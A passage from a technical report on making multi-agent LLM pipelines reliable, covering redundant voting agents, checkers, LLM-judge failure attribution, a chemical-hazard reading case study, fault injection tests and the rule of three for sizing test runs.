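| Use of the money | Searcher's effective reliability | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.900 | 0.830 |
| Three searchers, independent mistakes | 0.972 | 0.896 |
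| Three searchers, half of failures shared | 0.943 | 0.869 |
| Three searchers, 43% of the theoretical gain | 0.931 | 0.858 |
| One searcher on a better model, right 95% of the time | 0.950 | 0.876 |
| A checker that corrects half of the searcher's mistakes | 0.950 | 0.876 |

The fourth row uses the share of the theoretical gain that Nogueira and colleagues measured for groups of three programs. If that share applies here, a checker has to correct only 31% of the searcher's mistakes to match the vote, compared with 72% if the searchers' mistakes were independent.

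Whether any of these is worth paying for depends on how much a wrong brief costs. Suppose each agent call costs two cents, so tripling one agent adds $40 per 1,000 briefs. Tripling the searcher prevents at best 66 wrong briefs, at about 60 cents each, or a more realistic 29, at about $1.40 each. Tripling the planner prevents eight, at about $5 each. If a wrong brief costs almost nothing because a customer spots and reports it, even the searcher may not be worth tripling. If customers trade shares based on the briefs, even $5 is a low price for preventing a wrong one.

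The right choice also depends on the kind of fault. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran teams of agents on 100 tasks while deliberately losing, delaying or altering messages between them. Switching to another model recovered only 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures. Switching to a layout with an extra path that carried the worker's evidence straight to the final decision recovered 19.3% to 27.0%. The researchers did not match the two changes for cost. A better model can't use a message that never arrived, but it can read a page more carefully, so the result is weak evidence about a searcher that misreads pages.

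The extra path helped only when it bypassed the fault. When the message carrying the worker's evidence got lost, the path raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. When the original request got lost, the gain was at most 0.5 points, because the worker had no evidence to send. Across all runs with a fault, teams with the extra path succeeded 53% of the time, compared with about 3% for the other layouts. But five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the one handoff that the path bypasses, so the average advantage would be smaller with a more even mix of faults.

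Some evidence favours checkers. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When. In 72%, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An independent checker that reads such evidence could therefore catch many failures. Restoring the agent to a saved state from before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the others, the agent would often have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A language model judged what could have worked by reading each trace, and nobody ran the checkers. Contradicting evidence is also easier to spot when the reader knows that the run failed.

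### Failure rates from attribution

The calculation so far has used invented reliabilities, but attribution can supply real ones. *Reliability Importance Metrics* (2021), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes a family of measures that can be used both to decide where to add redundancy and to find the most likely cause of a failure.

Suppose the operator checks the results of 1,000 briefs and finds 171 failures. For each one, an engineer identifies the first agent to make a decisive error. An agent's failure rate is then

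failures attributed to the agent / runs in which no earlier agent had failed

If the planner caused 10 failures in 1,000 runs and the searcher caused 99 in the remaining 990, the searcher's failure rate is 99/990 = 10%. Dividing the analyst's 18 failures and the writer's 44 by the runs left after earlier components' failures gives rates of 2% and 5%.

Now suppose the operator instead uses a language-model judge that tends to attribute the searcher's mistakes to the writer. In this invented table, the rows show which component caused the failure, and the columns show which one the judge identified.

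| True culprit | Planner blamed | Searcher blamed | Analyst blamed | Writer blamed | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Searcher | 4 | 40 | 15 | 40 | 99 |
| Analyst | 1 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| Writer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 38 | 44 |
| **Judge's total** | 11 | 45 | 28 | 87 | 171 |

The judge is right in 92 of 171 cases, or 54%, about the same as the GPT-4o judge that was given whole logs in Who&When. Its totals imply a failure rate of 9.5% for the writer and 4.5% for the searcher, so the operator spends the money on tripling the writer. That would raise the pipeline's success rate only to 0.867, even if a program could compare three drafts as easily as three figures. The judge's figures predict 0.893. Tripling the searcher instead would have raised the rate to 0.896, so choosing the writer results in about 29 more wrong briefs per 1,000.

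Always blaming the searcher would be right in 58% of these failures, a higher accuracy than the judge's. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its totals are safe to use.

The operator can correct the totals without labelling all 171 failures by hand. An engineer could take a random 20 of the 87 runs blamed on the writer and replay them to test the suspected components. About nine would be the searcher's fault. Repeating this for the other columns and scaling up the results gives a fair estimate of the true totals, though samples of 20 leave a wide margin of error.

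Human labels can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When and found that 26 ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of 25 such runs, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator. Some of those labels are probably right, since a run can already be unrecoverable when the filter stops it. But an operator who relied on them would buy better web-browsing agents and never consider a second model provider, which might have kept some of the runs going.

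### Three models reading chemical hazards

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) works through this kind of decision for a real pipeline. The pipeline's agents find a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, capture it as images and read the official hazard statements from them. The researchers ran three versions of the last agent, one each on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A voter kept every statement that at least two of them reported. Each model read the pages for nine substances ten times.

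The researchers gave each probability as a range, because a few tests can't determine it exactly. They also allowed for uncertainty about the operational profile, the mix of requests that users will send. They assumed that 20% of requests would be for substances with one hazard statement and 80% for substances with several.

A Bayesian network combined these figures. It resembles a fault tree, but each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it, so causes need not be all-or-nothing. For each kind of request, the system's failure probability is

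F = V + (1 − V) × Φ

where V is the probability that the voter fails and Φ is the probability that at least two agents fail. However many agents the operator adds, F can't fall below V. Tunctürk and colleagues handled shared failures with a version of the beta-factor model, in which a fraction γ of the strongest agent's failures defeats all three agents. They then calculated F at both ends of each agent's range and averaged over the two kinds of request.

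| Arrangement | Failures in the test | Range for the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three agents | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |
| Vote, calculated with a voter that fails 5% of the time | – | 8.3% to 10.8% |

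The vote was much better than either weaker model but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. The calculated range assumes a voter that fails once in 1,000 requests. If the voter failed 5% of the time, most of the vote's advantage over Gemini would disappear.

Raising γ from 0 to 1 moved the top of the vote's range only from 6.2% to 7.2%. This is weak evidence that shared failures matter little, because the model ties them to the strongest agent, which hardly ever fails here. The bigger danger is that the two weaker models fail on the same page and outvote the strong one, and γ can't represent any tendency of those two to fail together. If all of Gemini's failures had coincided with Qwen's, the vote would have failed on about 8% of requests. In the test, none did, although about three would be expected by chance. The lack of overlap could easily be luck, because all of Gemini's failures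 came from one substance and Qwen's from three.

In practice, the vote failed only once, in a situation that the network left out. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, but Qwen omitted a statement. Operators should therefore test what the voter does when an agent is missing.

The ranges are also too narrow, because they come from counting ten readings of one page as ten separate tests. Counting substances instead of readings gave ranges of 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the vote. Nine substances are too few to show which of the two is better. Uncertainty about future use had less effect. Letting the share of one-statement substances vary between 5% and 35% widened the vote's original range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

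Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that adding agents gives "a more defensible reliability claim, not automatically a more reliable system". They advise comparing a redundant team with the best single agent, not the average one.

### Testing the design by injecting faults

Fault injection means planting a fault and observing how the system responds. It tests whether a voter or checker works as intended, which a calculation can't show. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. It traces a related practice, chaos engineering, to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that deliberately caused failures in the company's live systems.

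The operator should write down the expected response before each test. For the business-brief team, the list might include:

| Planted fault | Expected response |
|---|---|
| One searcher reports $48 million | The voter passes on $100 million |
| All three searchers receive the misleading page | The checker opens the annual report and rejects $48 million |
| One searcher never replies | The voter calls a spare, and does not pass on a lone answer |
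| The analyst's message lacks a reporting period | The message check returns it to the analyst |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a similar list. In one entry, two agents agree on a wrong answer, and a majority vote or an independent critic is supposed to catch the error. In a team of three, those two agents would outvote the third, so the test would fail unless the team also had a critic.

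A careful test includes matching runs without the fault and confirms that the fault reached its target. Zhou and colleagues did both. They excluded 318 of 16,200 planned faults because the run ended before the fault reached its target, and counting them would have made the results less clear. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that plants faults in agent messages, model calls and tool calls, and saves matching traces of normal and faulty runs. Engineers still have to compare the traces.

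Zhou and colleagues also used fault injection to compare protective measures. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates repaired 68% of 106 failures, and checking the evidence and fetching it again repaired the other 32%, with no overlap. In a follow-up test, the two measures together rescued all 18 runs in a linear team when the fault corrupted only the first message, but none when it also corrupted the replacement.

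A correct final answer can hide a problem. In another of their tests, a team with an extra path succeeded in every run, yet in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted bad evidence along the way. The extra path made up for the failed check, so an operator who looked only at the results would not have known about the failure.

### How many test runs are enough

If a fault gets through with probability p, the chance that it never does so in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

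(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect researchers to use it when a side effect has not appeared in a trial. The rule works well for more than about 30 runs, and the table uses the exact formula for fewer.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate that the runs can rule out |
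|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 18 | Above 15% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 880,000 | Above 3.4 per million |

A perfect score on a small test is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. *AgentCheck* (2026) planted 12 kinds of fault in tool results and scored each of five agent set-ups out of ten on each kind. Several scored ten out of ten on failed tool calls, but a set-up with a true failure rate as high as 26% could plausibly do the same. The low scores are more informative. Average scores on the four kinds of bad data were only 4.2 to 5.2 out of ten, so silent faults were again the hardest to handle.

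The runs also have to be different enough to count separately. GPT-5-mini's 90 correct readings would rule out a failure rate above about 3% if each counted separately, but they covered only nine substances, and nine successes rule out only rates above 28%. Similarly, the failure rate for a subgroup has to be judged from the runs in that subgroup. If 15 of 300 successful briefs concerned companies that report in a foreign currency, the failure rate for such companies could still be as high as 18%.

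*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that finding no side effects means little unless the researchers looked for them thoroughly. An operator should likewise test on briefs with known answers, because a silent failure would otherwise count as a success.

Fault injection lets an operator test for low failure rates with far fewer runs. Suppose a misleading page turns up in one brief in 100. If the operator plants such a page in 300 runs and the checker catches it every time, fewer than 1% of these faults should get through. Misleading pages would then cause fewer than one wrong brief in 10,000. To show the same thing without planting pages, the operator would need 30,000 briefs with no such failure. This method works only if the planted pages are as hard to spot as real ones, so the operator should build them from pages that have already fooled a searcher.
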